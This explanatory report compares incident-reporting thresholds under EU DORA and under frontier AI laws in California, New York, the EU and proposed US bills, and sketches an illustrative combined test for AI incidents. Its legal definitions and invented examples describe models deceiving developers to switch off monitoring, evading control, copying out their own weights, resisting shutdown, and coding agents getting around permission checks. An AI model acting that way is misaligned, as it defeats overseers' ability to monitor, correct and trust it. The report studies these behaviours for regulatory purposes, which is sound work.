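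The ESAs noticed this firm in a sector with few incidents. A bank that made the same mistake would be much harder to spot among more than 2,000 incidents at banks. Underreporting is even harder to detect, because a firm that wrongly classifies an incident as minor sends no report to check. The ESAs suspect a different gap in the banks' data, which is that banks reported too few incidents as payment-related, possibly because they did not select every type that applied.

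During 2025 the ESAs ran only basic checks on submissions and accepted about 93% of them. A new IT tool, planned for 2026, is meant to add fuller automated validation and feedback. It should catch a date entered in a field for money, but it can't check whether a bank was right to decide that complaints about an outage were not "repetitive". Supervisors would have to look at the bank's own records to check that.

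### What a cutoff on cost would have dropped

If the EU had used only a cutoff on the firm's costs in 2025, even a €1,000 cutoff would have excluded about half of the 3,383 incidents, because firms reported lower costs or none. Excluding incidents with a blank cost field too would have raised the share to about 65%. A realistic cutoff would be far higher, perhaps DORA's own €100,000, and would probably have excluded many more.

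Correcting the staff costs would make little difference. At €60 an hour, an incident with no other costs would reach €100,000 only after almost 1,700 hours of work, or more than 40 people working full-time for a week.

The comparison does not prove that the combined test is better. If supervisors had no use for reports on low-cost incidents, dropping them would be an advantage of a cost cutoff. The data also include only incidents that passed DORA's test, so they cannot show how many expensive incidents, like the hypothetical €5 million currency error, a cost cutoff would have added.

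A better argument against relying on cost is that DORA counts only the firm's own costs. When TARGET failed, some people received their pensions late, but a bank that owed them no compensation may have had hardly any costs. A break-in can also matter to supervisors even if it costs the firm little.

### Did firms contain the damage, or are the thresholds too low?

The ESAs suggest that harm was limited at least partly because firms detected incidents in time, acted quickly and had safeguards that kept failures from spreading. Firms' descriptions of their responses fit this account. Most first restored the service with a quick technical fix, then improved their monitoring, testing or the way they introduce changes to their systems.

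But low thresholds would produce the same figures. If a rule makes many mild incidents reportable, most reported incidents will be mild, however well or badly firms respond to them. The ESAs had some reason to expect this, because their tests before adoption had suggested that payment firms would overreport somewhat.

In the statistics, incidents that affected fewer than 1,000 clients can include both well-contained faults and faults in features that few clients use. For example, a fault in a hypothetical bank's central system threatens to lock out all 50,000 customers, but engineers isolate it, so only 400 lose access, for three hours, and many of them complain. At a second hypothetical bank, a fault disables a minor feature that only 400 customers use, also for three hours. Both incidents are major, the first through downtime and reputation and the second through downtime and clients.

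To tell such cases apart, supervisors would need to know how much harm an incident could have done without the firm's response. The percentage of the service's users affected would help a little, since it was 100% in the second bank's incident and less than 1% in the first bank's. Firms report these percentages, but the ESAs published only a breakdown by number of clients.

Another weakness of the ESAs' reading is that the data leave out the best examples of containment. If a bank switches to a backup system within ten minutes, the incident will probably meet fewer than two thresholds, and the bank will not report it. Most of the reported incidents qualified at least partly through duration or downtime. Firms may have limited how many clients these incidents affected, but many did not end quickly.

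None of this shows that the thresholds are too low, since a supervisor may want to know about a three-hour outage at a small bank even if it affected only 400 people. Both explanations could also be partly true. Supervisors could learn more by taking a random sample of reports, including some with little harm, and recording how often they used the information.

The 10% share for cybersecurity is just as hard to interpret. The ESAs think it may show that firms' defences work, and they cite an EBA survey in which the share of banks that had suffered at least one successful attack leading to a major incident fell from 35% to 28%. But neither figure includes undetected intrusions.

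The 10% share also depends on how many other incidents firms report. If stricter thresholds had halved the number of other incidents, the cybersecurity share would have risen to about 18% with no additional attacks. The absolute number, roughly 340, is therefore more informative. About a third of these incidents were denial-of-service attacks, and nearly as many involved the theft or manipulation of data. *ESMA's ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents (2026)* adds that firms should strengthen their defences because of recent advances in AI tools.

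### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is already revising its incident reporting rules, but for DORA the revision mainly concerns where firms send their reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would create a single EU portal for reporting incidents under DORA, NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

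Several governments objected that the portal, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA would run, was too complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents key outstanding*. A store of reports on the weak points of Europe's banks would be an attractive target. More than a dozen governments supported a compromise that would let each country set up its own entry point, with ENISA running only an information point to help firms find the right one.

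The Council, which represents the national governments, was due to agree its position at the end of June 2026. It took the item off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time, as the Czech association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The governments agreed on 21 October and kept the national entry points. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), although Germany objected mainly over trade secrets. Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can begin only after that, so none of these changes to incident reporting is law yet.

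Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's June 2026 draft would change DORA's thresholds. The draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amends only Article 19 of DORA, changing the channel through which firms report major incidents and, voluntarily, significant cyber threats. The member states' October position may differ in its details, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the same move from an EU portal to national ones.

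Under the June draft, firms would not have to use the new channel until at least 18 months after the law enters into force. If the law entered into force in July 2027, the obligation would begin in January 2029 at the earliest.

The thresholds could still change later. Under the June draft, the Commission would have six months from the law's entry into force to compare the definitions, thresholds and deadlines in DORA, NIS2 and several other laws. ENISA would then write guidelines that analyse the thresholds and, where appropriate, suggest how to harmonise them. White reports that the October position also includes provisions for a more harmonised framework. The guidelines could not amend the Classification Regulation, but the Commission could amend it in response. To harmonise DORA with NIS2, the Commission would have to reconcile how many thresholds an incident must meet as well as the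 numbers themselves, because an outage must normally meet two thresholds under DORA but only one under NIS2.

The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued in February that simplification "cannot stop at the portal" and asked for a single reporting template, a common 72-hour deadline for substantive reports and a common starting point for counting deadlines. A shared template would save a bank from describing the same break-in separately to its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. The 72-hour deadline is harder to reconcile with DORA, which requires a first notice within hours so that supervisors can warn others while an incident is still spreading.

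The Council does want to raise the threshold for reporting breaches of personal data. Companies must now report a breach to the data protection authority unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to KIberblick, the Council's position would require them to report only breaches likely to pose a *high* risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. If a criminal broke into a bank's recruitment website and could have copied a few CVs, the bank might then have to tell its financial supervisor, under DORA's malicious-access trigger, but no longer the data protection authority.

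## How do frontier AI laws define a serious incident?

The frontier AI laws of California and New York both include the figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither figure alone makes an incident reportable, and some incidents must be reported even if they injure one person or no one. The EU's AI Act has no such figures.

### California's four types of incident

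California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four types:

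| Type | What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | It results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A model does one of three dangerous things listed in the law | It contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
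| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

An incident has to fit only one type, so SB 53 is a list of alternatives, like the NIS2 rules for cloud companies. But every type on the list joins at least two conditions:

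```
critical safety incident = (weights breach AND injury)
                           OR (dangerous conduct AND harm above a cutoff)
                           OR (loss of control AND injury)
                           OR (deception AND no test AND increased risk)
```

Under DORA, any two of the six thresholds are enough, whereas California's law pairs each type of event with a specific condition that no other can replace. If thieves stole the weights of a model that cost $5 billion to develop, newspapers around the world reported it, and copies turned up in ten countries, the theft would still not be a critical safety incident unless it resulted in death or bodily injury.

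### What the two figures decide

The figures come from the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above either figure, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
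- evades the control of its developer or user

If a model attacks a shipping company's computers with no human supervising it and nobody is hurt, only the amount of damage determines whether the attack counts as catastrophic harm. An attack that causes $1.1 billion in damage counts, but one that causes $900 million does not.

Other incidents fall outside the definition however much harm they cause. If engineers at a power company rely on a model's faulty calculations and destroy $3 billion of equipment, the incident does not count, because the model did none of the three things on the list. The casualty and damage thresholds also apply separately, so an attack that seriously injures 40 people and does $900 million in damage meets neither.

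The law is slightly unclear about how much harm must occur. It covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the natural reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has materialised only when there are more than 50 casualties. But the law gives no figure for "harm" itself, so a regulator could argue that an attack capable of killing hundreds counts even if it killed five.

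The law also leaves out some causes of harm. A risk is not catastrophic if it comes from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, or from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

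### Where one injury is enough

The required harm is far smaller for incidents involving model weights or loss of control. The law requires only "bodily injury", without the word "serious" or a minimum number of people. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot escapes its operators' control and the robot breaks a worker's wrist, the developer has to report it. No report is required if the model instead wrecks $300 million of machinery and nobody is hurt. Gluck's chart adds loss of property to this type of incident, but the law does not.

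SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the term could cover anything from a robot that does not respond to a stop command for two seconds to a model that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach. The injury requirement excludes most trivial cases, which may be the best argument for it.

A definition that requires harm works less well for stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and use the copy in September to help make a poison that injures one person. The theft becomes reportable in September at the earliest, and only if the developer learns that its model played a part. By then the authorities have lost six months they could have spent looking for the thieves. DORA's regulators chose not to wait for harm before requiring banks to report break-ins.

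Deception is the only type of incident that requires no harm. The developer must judge whether the model's behaviour shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law provides no measure of that increase. The exclusion for tests is easier to apply, but it means that no report is required even if a model deceives its developer in every test designed to provoke deception.

### New York's version and the deadlines

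The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's four incident types and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

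The deadlines differ:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
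| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's wording addresses a weakness in DORA, which lets a firm gain time by delaying its classification. A developer in New York that has the relevant facts on Monday cannot easily wait until Friday to "determine" that an incident has occurred. But the law joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one applies, so a developer might still try to rely on the later one.

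The 24-hour deadline applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already fit one of the four types. Stolen weights and loss of control qualify only once someone has been hurt, so a developer that discovers a theft and has good reason to fear an attack the next day has no duty under this rule to warn anyone. Only deception can trigger the deadline before any harm has occurred.

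### The combination that New York gave up

The RAISE Act originally used a different definition. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a "safety incident" had to be one of several listed kinds, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. It also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate's text of that version.

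This was the closest either state came to a combined test that didn't require an injury. A developer had to establish both that a certain kind of event had happened and that it made a catastrophe more likely. The theft of a model's weights could have qualified on the day it happened, if the developer had evidence that the model was dangerous.

However, the final law covers some incidents that the original version might not have, such as a loss of control that breaks one person's wrist but has no bearing on the risk of a catastrophe.

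New York changed its definition as part of an agreement between the governor and legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the amendments as largely aligning the law with California's. Sharing a definition is sensible because a developer can then classify an incident once, but this is not evidence that California's definition is better than the one New York replaced.

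### The EU's list of harms

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the harm. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
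- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU's AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious, whatever kind of behaviour led to it. For example, the incident can be serious if a user follows a model's dangerous medical advice and dies. The same death would not be reportable in California, because nobody stole the model's weights, nobody lost control of the model and fewer than 51 people were hurt.

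The list has no figures, but most of its items contain the word "serious", so developers still have to judge magnitude. The exception is the item on fundamental rights, under which a single job applicant rejected because of a model's bias could in principle qualify as a serious incident.

Article 55 applies this definition to frontier AI. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

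"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show it complies with Article 55.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the developer becomes aware of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
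| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when developers reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm, even if they have no proof. They must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

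The Code's second row covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) of the Act does not mention. A developer that had not signed the Code would therefore have to decide whether the theft of model weights counts as serious harm to property. It probably does if the model was expensive and secret, but the company could argue that the harm is not serious because it still has its own copy. The Code largely removes this doubt for signatories.

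The deadlines do not rank incidents by severity. A developer has ten days to report a death but two to report a power cut, even though a death is worse than many power cuts. The likely reason is that authorities can still limit the damage from a failing power grid. The Code took three of its four deadlines from Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The Commission's draft guidance on that article, published in September 2025, also helps to interpret the shared definition but sets no thresholds for frontier models.

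### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. Two bills that House members proposed in summer 2026 would define incidents more broadly than state laws do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, adopts California's four types of incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, would therefore be a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill omits the ambiguous "or" in New York's law. An earlier draft had allowed 15 days.

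The FRONTIER Act would cover the theft in March, whereas California's law would not cover it until September. But the Act would also cover trivial unauthorised access, such as an employee opening a folder of weights without the right permission and closing it again. DORA's malicious-access trigger would exclude this. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control either, so without an injury requirement it would not distinguish a runaway model from an agent that deletes the wrong file.

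The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed, goes further. It has no casualty or damage figures and would require a report within seven days of any of these:

- behaviour showing that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get around safeguards
- theft of weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to get its weights out
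- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, with possible serious effects on security or public safety
- capabilities that could seriously help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation

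Several of these are not incidents in the usual sense. A developer that discovers in its own laboratory that a new model can break into industrial control systems would have to report that capability, even if the model has never used it outside the laboratory. The nearest equivalent in DORA is a significant cyber threat, which firms may report but do not have to.

A near miss occurs when one of the first five events was reasonably likely and threatened national security or public safety, and only luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, it is a near miss if a terrorist obtains usable instructions for a weapon and then loses interest, but not if the developer's filter blocks the instructions. This seems a good distinction, because the government learns much less about what might go wrong next time from a safeguard that worked.

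The first category is the most likely to cause overreporting. Coding agents sometimes try another route when a permission check blocks them, and the bill sets no minimum severity for "getting around safeguards". A company that runs millions of agents might have to report such behaviour every day. The Secretary would have to minimise undue burdens when writing the rules, and could perhaps include a threshold in them.

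The bill also treats tests differently from how California's law does. It exempts behaviour in a test designed to provoke it only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. Deception in a realistic test would therefore count as an incident if it indicated that the model would deceive in real use.

Neither bill was close to becoming law in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress passed either bill, California and New York could let developers meet their state duties by following the federal rules, provided these were at least roughly as strict.

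### Five invented events

The following table applies the definitions to five invented events. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent evades its operators and wrecks $300 million of machinery, with no injuries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
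| A model gives a criminal expert help with a toxin that kills 20 people and injures nobody else | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, and no harm follows | Only if it shows increased catastrophic risk | The same, unless it is also a loss of control | Yes | No |
| A model's wrong medical advice leads to one death | No | No | No | Yes |

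These events were chosen because the laws treat them differently, so the number of events each law leaves unreported does not measure its quality. The third omission is the hardest to defend, though, because a frontier model contributed to twenty deaths and neither state requires the developer to report it. The common picture of a single high cutoff is nearly accurate for this event, which fits only one type of incident, and that type has a numerical threshold.

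The EU's list of harms does not cover the fourth event, because a model that deceives its developer has not yet killed anyone or damaged anything.

None of the five texts lets several weak signs add up to a reportable incident, which is the main purpose of DORA's test. Suppose a developer in California discovers a breach of its weights, a brief loss of control and an unexplained gap in its monitoring in the same week, with no injuries. None of these events meets the definition for its type of incident, and the law doesn't allow them to be counted together. The Code of Practice lets developers combine similar serious incidents in one report, but this only reduces paperwork, since each incident is already serious.

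### Why legislators chose these definitions

California's legislators wrote that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and help them respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's legislators gave nearly the same reason. This reason supports early warning, so it fits badly with a rule that counts the theft of model weights as an incident only after someone has been injured as a result.

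Other aims favored a narrower definition. California legislators wanted reporting to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", and an injury is easier to establish than a risk. They also had to reckon with Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build up evidence for future regulation. If that was the purpose, the definition is an odd choice, because qualifying events should be very rare and a yearly summary of zero incidents provides little evidence.

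The legislators did not explain in their findings why they chose 50 people or $1 billion. Political feasibility probably explains the law's overall shape better than any theory of thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared several state bills and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

The definition may also be hard to correct. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "critical safety incident". New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting with its first report in 2028. DORA's thresholds are easier to revise because the European Commission sets them.

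### Severity scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has come closest to a general severity scale for AI. Its 2024 definitions run from a hazard, which could lead to harm, through an incident and a serious incident to a disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society. None of these levels has a numerical threshold. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including severity. The criteria describe incidents so that countries can compare their records, but they do not determine whether a developer has to report an incident, and there is no rule for how many criteria an incident must meet.

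A 2025 federal bill would have had the Department of Energy test advanced models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These incidents included loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and the erosion of civil liberties. Because the department would have looked for them in advance, the bill didn't need a threshold for developers to apply when an incident occurred.

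DORA does not appear in any of the American definitions, and California's legislators do not cite it among their reasons. They drew on a report by a state working group on frontier AI. It is unclear whether they would have rejected a test like DORA's or never considered one.

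## What would a combined test for frontier AI incidents look like?

The structure of DORA's test would carry over to frontier AI quite easily. To qualify, an incident would have to meet one basic condition and either a standalone trigger or two criteria. The criteria need more work, because DORA mostly measures a firm's failure to provide a service, and a frontier model can do harm while working perfectly.

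None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU uses a combined test. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria, drawing on DORA and on rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and aviation. The flowchart is for deciding when governments should coordinate internationally on an AI incident, but much of the reasoning also applies to deciding when a developer should file a report.

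### What each criterion would measure

| DORA criterion | Possible equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Critical services | A frontier model, its safeguards or its weights contributed to the event |
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | People exposed to the model's harmful outputs or actions |
| Reputational impact | None |
| Duration and downtime | Time until the developer contains the event |
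| Geographical spread | Countries affected, or other deployments with the same flaw |
| Data losses | Unauthorised access to the weights |
| Economic impact | Losses to anyone, not only to the developer |

Under DORA, financial firms count the clients an incident affected, but an AI developer can rarely tell who was harmed. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller, the developer may learn from its logs that 150,000 people received the answer, but not how many of them took that dose. The number of people exposed will overstate the harm, often by a lot.

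DORA's alternative threshold of 10% of clients would be nearly useless for the largest chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures imply about 800 million weekly users, so an incident would have to affect more than 80 million people to exceed the threshold.

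Downtime is a poor measure of harm. A model can help a criminal write malware without any interruption to its service. If the developer then takes the model offline, a downtime criterion would count the outage as harm even though it was meant to stop the misuse. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026) similarly argues that the severity levels software companies use assume that a failure is visible and persistent. A language model may make an error in only 30% of attempts, which looks minor in spot checks but can be critical at scale.

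Time to containment is a better measure if the rule defines containment narrowly. Gomez and colleagues separate four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the effects on society. The first takes hours to assess and the last can take years, so a reporting rule should define containment as the first. If an AI agent sends fraudulent invoices, the developer has contained the event once the agent stops, even if the victims wait months for their money. The developer may never contain a theft of model weights, because the thieves can keep running their copy.

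If the clock started when a flaw first appeared in a model, which can be as early as the end of training, almost every flaw would exceed 24 hours before anyone noticed it. Starting it at the first harmful output or action avoids this, although problems the developer discovers late will still exceed the limit.

Spread could mean countries, as it does under DORA, but for a chatbot that people use all over the world this is close to automatic. It is more informative to learn that another deployment has the same flaw, because then fixing one product will not end the problem. In the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues, harm can spread in three ways:

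- **Supply chain:** products built on the same model or component inherit its fault.
- **Capability:** someone reproduces the harmful behaviour elsewhere, for example by copying a technique or fine-tuning another model.
- **Emergent:** the harm grows through the way people and AI systems interact, without any shared component.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a non-AI example of the first kind. One faulty update disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices.

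A developer can see its own products but usually not its competitors'. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear how the agreement works in practice. A regulator could also compare the reports it receives. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must already include root causes and patterns from their monitoring in reports of serious incidents.

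The cost criterion needs the biggest change. The European Commission's rule that a firm counts only its own costs works reasonably well for banks, which often have to compensate the people they harm. But suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer records, which costs the company $3 million, and the agent's developer refunds a $200 subscription. If only the developer's costs counted, the incident would look trivial.

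Two of DORA's criteria, media coverage and data losses, are better left out of the count. Media coverage is a poor guide because strange chatbot behaviour makes news whether or not it matters, while slow harm often goes unreported. Gomez and colleagues note that reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, although there was no evidence that the problem had improved. The nearest equivalent to data losses is theft of a model's weights, which is serious enough to be a trigger on its own. A leak of users' conversations would still count through the number of people exposed.

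### An illustrative rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration. No regulator has proposed it, and all of its numbers are placeholders.

```
reportable = a frontier model, its safeguards or its weights contributed
             AND (any standalone trigger OR at least 2 of the 5 criteria)
```

The standalone triggers are:

- a person's death
- unauthorised access to the model's weights
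- a model acting without permission inside a real outside system, such as another company's network

The five criteria are:

- more than 100,000 people exposed
- more than 24 hours to containment
- effects in two or more countries
- losses of more than $1 million to anyone
- the same flaw found in another deployment, meaning another model or another company's product

The figures of 100,000 people and 24 hours come straight from DORA, which set them for financial firms and not for chatbots.

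Public health has had a rule with this structure since 2007. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report a health event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always reportable.

Several words in the illustrative rule would need careful definitions. "Contributed" cannot require proof, because the developer may need weeks to establish what happened. The health rules cover events "caused by or associated with" a disease for the same reason. A reasonable suspicion would probably be the right standard, but it must be a suspicion about the model's role, because some users of a very popular chatbot die every day for unrelated reasons.

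"Event" needs a lower limit. Otherwise, a chatbot giving 200,000 people in 30 countries the wrong release date for a film would meet two criteria. One solution is to require some harm from a fixed list, such as the ten types in the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which include physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights. This would exclude the film error but not an error that cost each of 200,000 people ten cents. The basic condition would then exclude very little, which is also the weakness of DORA's critical-services condition.

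"Unauthorised" is also too broad, because it covers trivial access by employees, as the FRONTIER Act does. Requiring malicious access, as DORA does, would solve this, but it is unclear whether a model that copies out its own weights can have malicious intent in the legal sense. Naming this case separately would be simpler.

### An invented example

An assistant built on a frontier model starts wrongly telling people that their home insurance renews automatically. The developer notices after 30 hours and corrects the error at once. By then 140,000 people in four countries have received the advice, and some of them let their insurance lapse.

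| Criterion | When the developer notices | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 140,000: met | 140,000: met |
| Time to containment | 30 hours: met | 30 hours: met |
| Countries | Four: met | Four: met |
| Losses to anyone | Unknown | $6 million from uninsured fires and floods: met |
| Same flaw elsewhere | Unknown | Not found |

The incident is reportable on the second day, when the authorities can still warn people to check their policies. With a single cutoff of $1 million in losses, it would become reportable only after enough uninsured homes had burned or flooded. Under California's law it would never be reportable, because nobody was injured and the model did none of the dangerous things the law lists.

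### The case for a combination

As the example shows, the main attraction of a combined test is that a developer can apply it without a final damage figure. Developers often see the event that creates a risk but not the harm that follows, and the people who see the harm may not know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". A developer could normally use its own logs to estimate the number of people exposed, the number of countries and the time to containment.

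A combined test can also catch harm that is moderate in several ways at once. The MIT tracker rates each type of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Gomez and colleagues adopted this scale and treated an incident as severe if it reached level 4 for any one type. When they applied it to psychological harm among chatbot users, several categories reached level 3 but none reached level 4, and their method could not add the scores together. The case passed their flowchart only because it crossed borders. A combined test could count several level-3 scores as enough.

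Yet the same team considered the number of people affected, duration and economic impact as separate criteria and rejected all three. They argued that severity already covers these, so counting them separately would duplicate the severity rating. They also objected that fixed thresholds would exclude grave harm to small groups, harm that is not financial, and incidents just below the threshold.

The second objection is weaker against a two-of-five rule than against a single cutoff, because an incident that affects fewer than 100,000 people can still qualify by meeting two other criteria. Duplication is a real problem, but the alternative, a severity rating, requires someone to judge how bad the harm is. Gomez and colleagues found their own severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. Counts of countries and hours are cruder, but two developers are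 more likely to agree on them.

A headcount also doesn't reflect who is affected. A minor billing error affecting 110,000 adults would exceed the exposure threshold, but sexual deepfakes of 50,000 children would not. Gomez and colleagues suggest rating incidents as more severe when they affect vulnerable groups. The illustrative rule could similarly set a lower threshold for children, though that number would also need to be justified.

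### Grave events that meet only one criterion

Suppose a model controls machinery in a chemical plant and causes a leak that seriously injures 40 workers. Nobody dies, the leak stops within an hour, and no other deployment has the flaw. Medical bills and repairs exceed $1 million, but the event meets no other criterion, so the developer does not have to report it. A rule that covers bad insurance advice but not this leak would be hard to defend.

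Standalone triggers are meant for such cases, and serious injury could be added to the list to cover them. But each trigger covers only a danger that somebody anticipated. The three in the illustrative rule do not cover a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon to a terrorist who is arrested before anyone is hurt. They also do not cover a model that deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, which California's law can cover.

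Gomez and colleagues give a useful test for choosing triggers. In their view, an incident should skip the other criteria if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. They apply this to three events:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- theft of the weights of a model that could seriously help people do harm, if nobody has confirmed containment
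- a developer's loss of the confirmed ability to correct a system or shut it down

The first and third would fill gaps in the illustrative rule. The second is narrower than the rule's trigger for weights because it covers only dangerous models.

Another remedy is to add a second, higher threshold for each criterion, as the EU's old payments rule did. Losses of $100 million could then make an incident reportable even if it met no other criterion. More triggers and higher thresholds would together catch most grave events of a known kind. But the combination of criteria would matter less as regulators added more of them. With ten triggers and five higher thresholds, the rule would work mainly as a list of alternatives, like the EU's rules for cloud companies, and regulators would have to justify every item on it.

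### Criteria that move together

For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, 100,000 people is one user in 8,000. A flaw that reaches that many people will almost certainly affect people in two countries, and it may well have lasted more than a day. The exposure, country and containment criteria would then measure much the same thing, which is how widely people use the model. A flaw in the model itself would usually also affect other companies' products built on it, so the fifth criterion is not independent either.

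The largest developers would then overreport, because a second criterion filters out few minor incidents if those that meet the first nearly always meet the second too. Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of reports but would not make the criteria more independent.

A better reply is to merge the exposure, countries and containment criteria into one criterion for reach, and to count a flaw in another deployment only if it appears in a different model. An incident would then have to meet two of three criteria: wide reach, large losses, and the same flaw in another model. This removes most of the double counting, but also much of the early warning. The insurance error would meet only the reach criterion on the second day, and the developer might not have to report it until losses passed $1 million months later.

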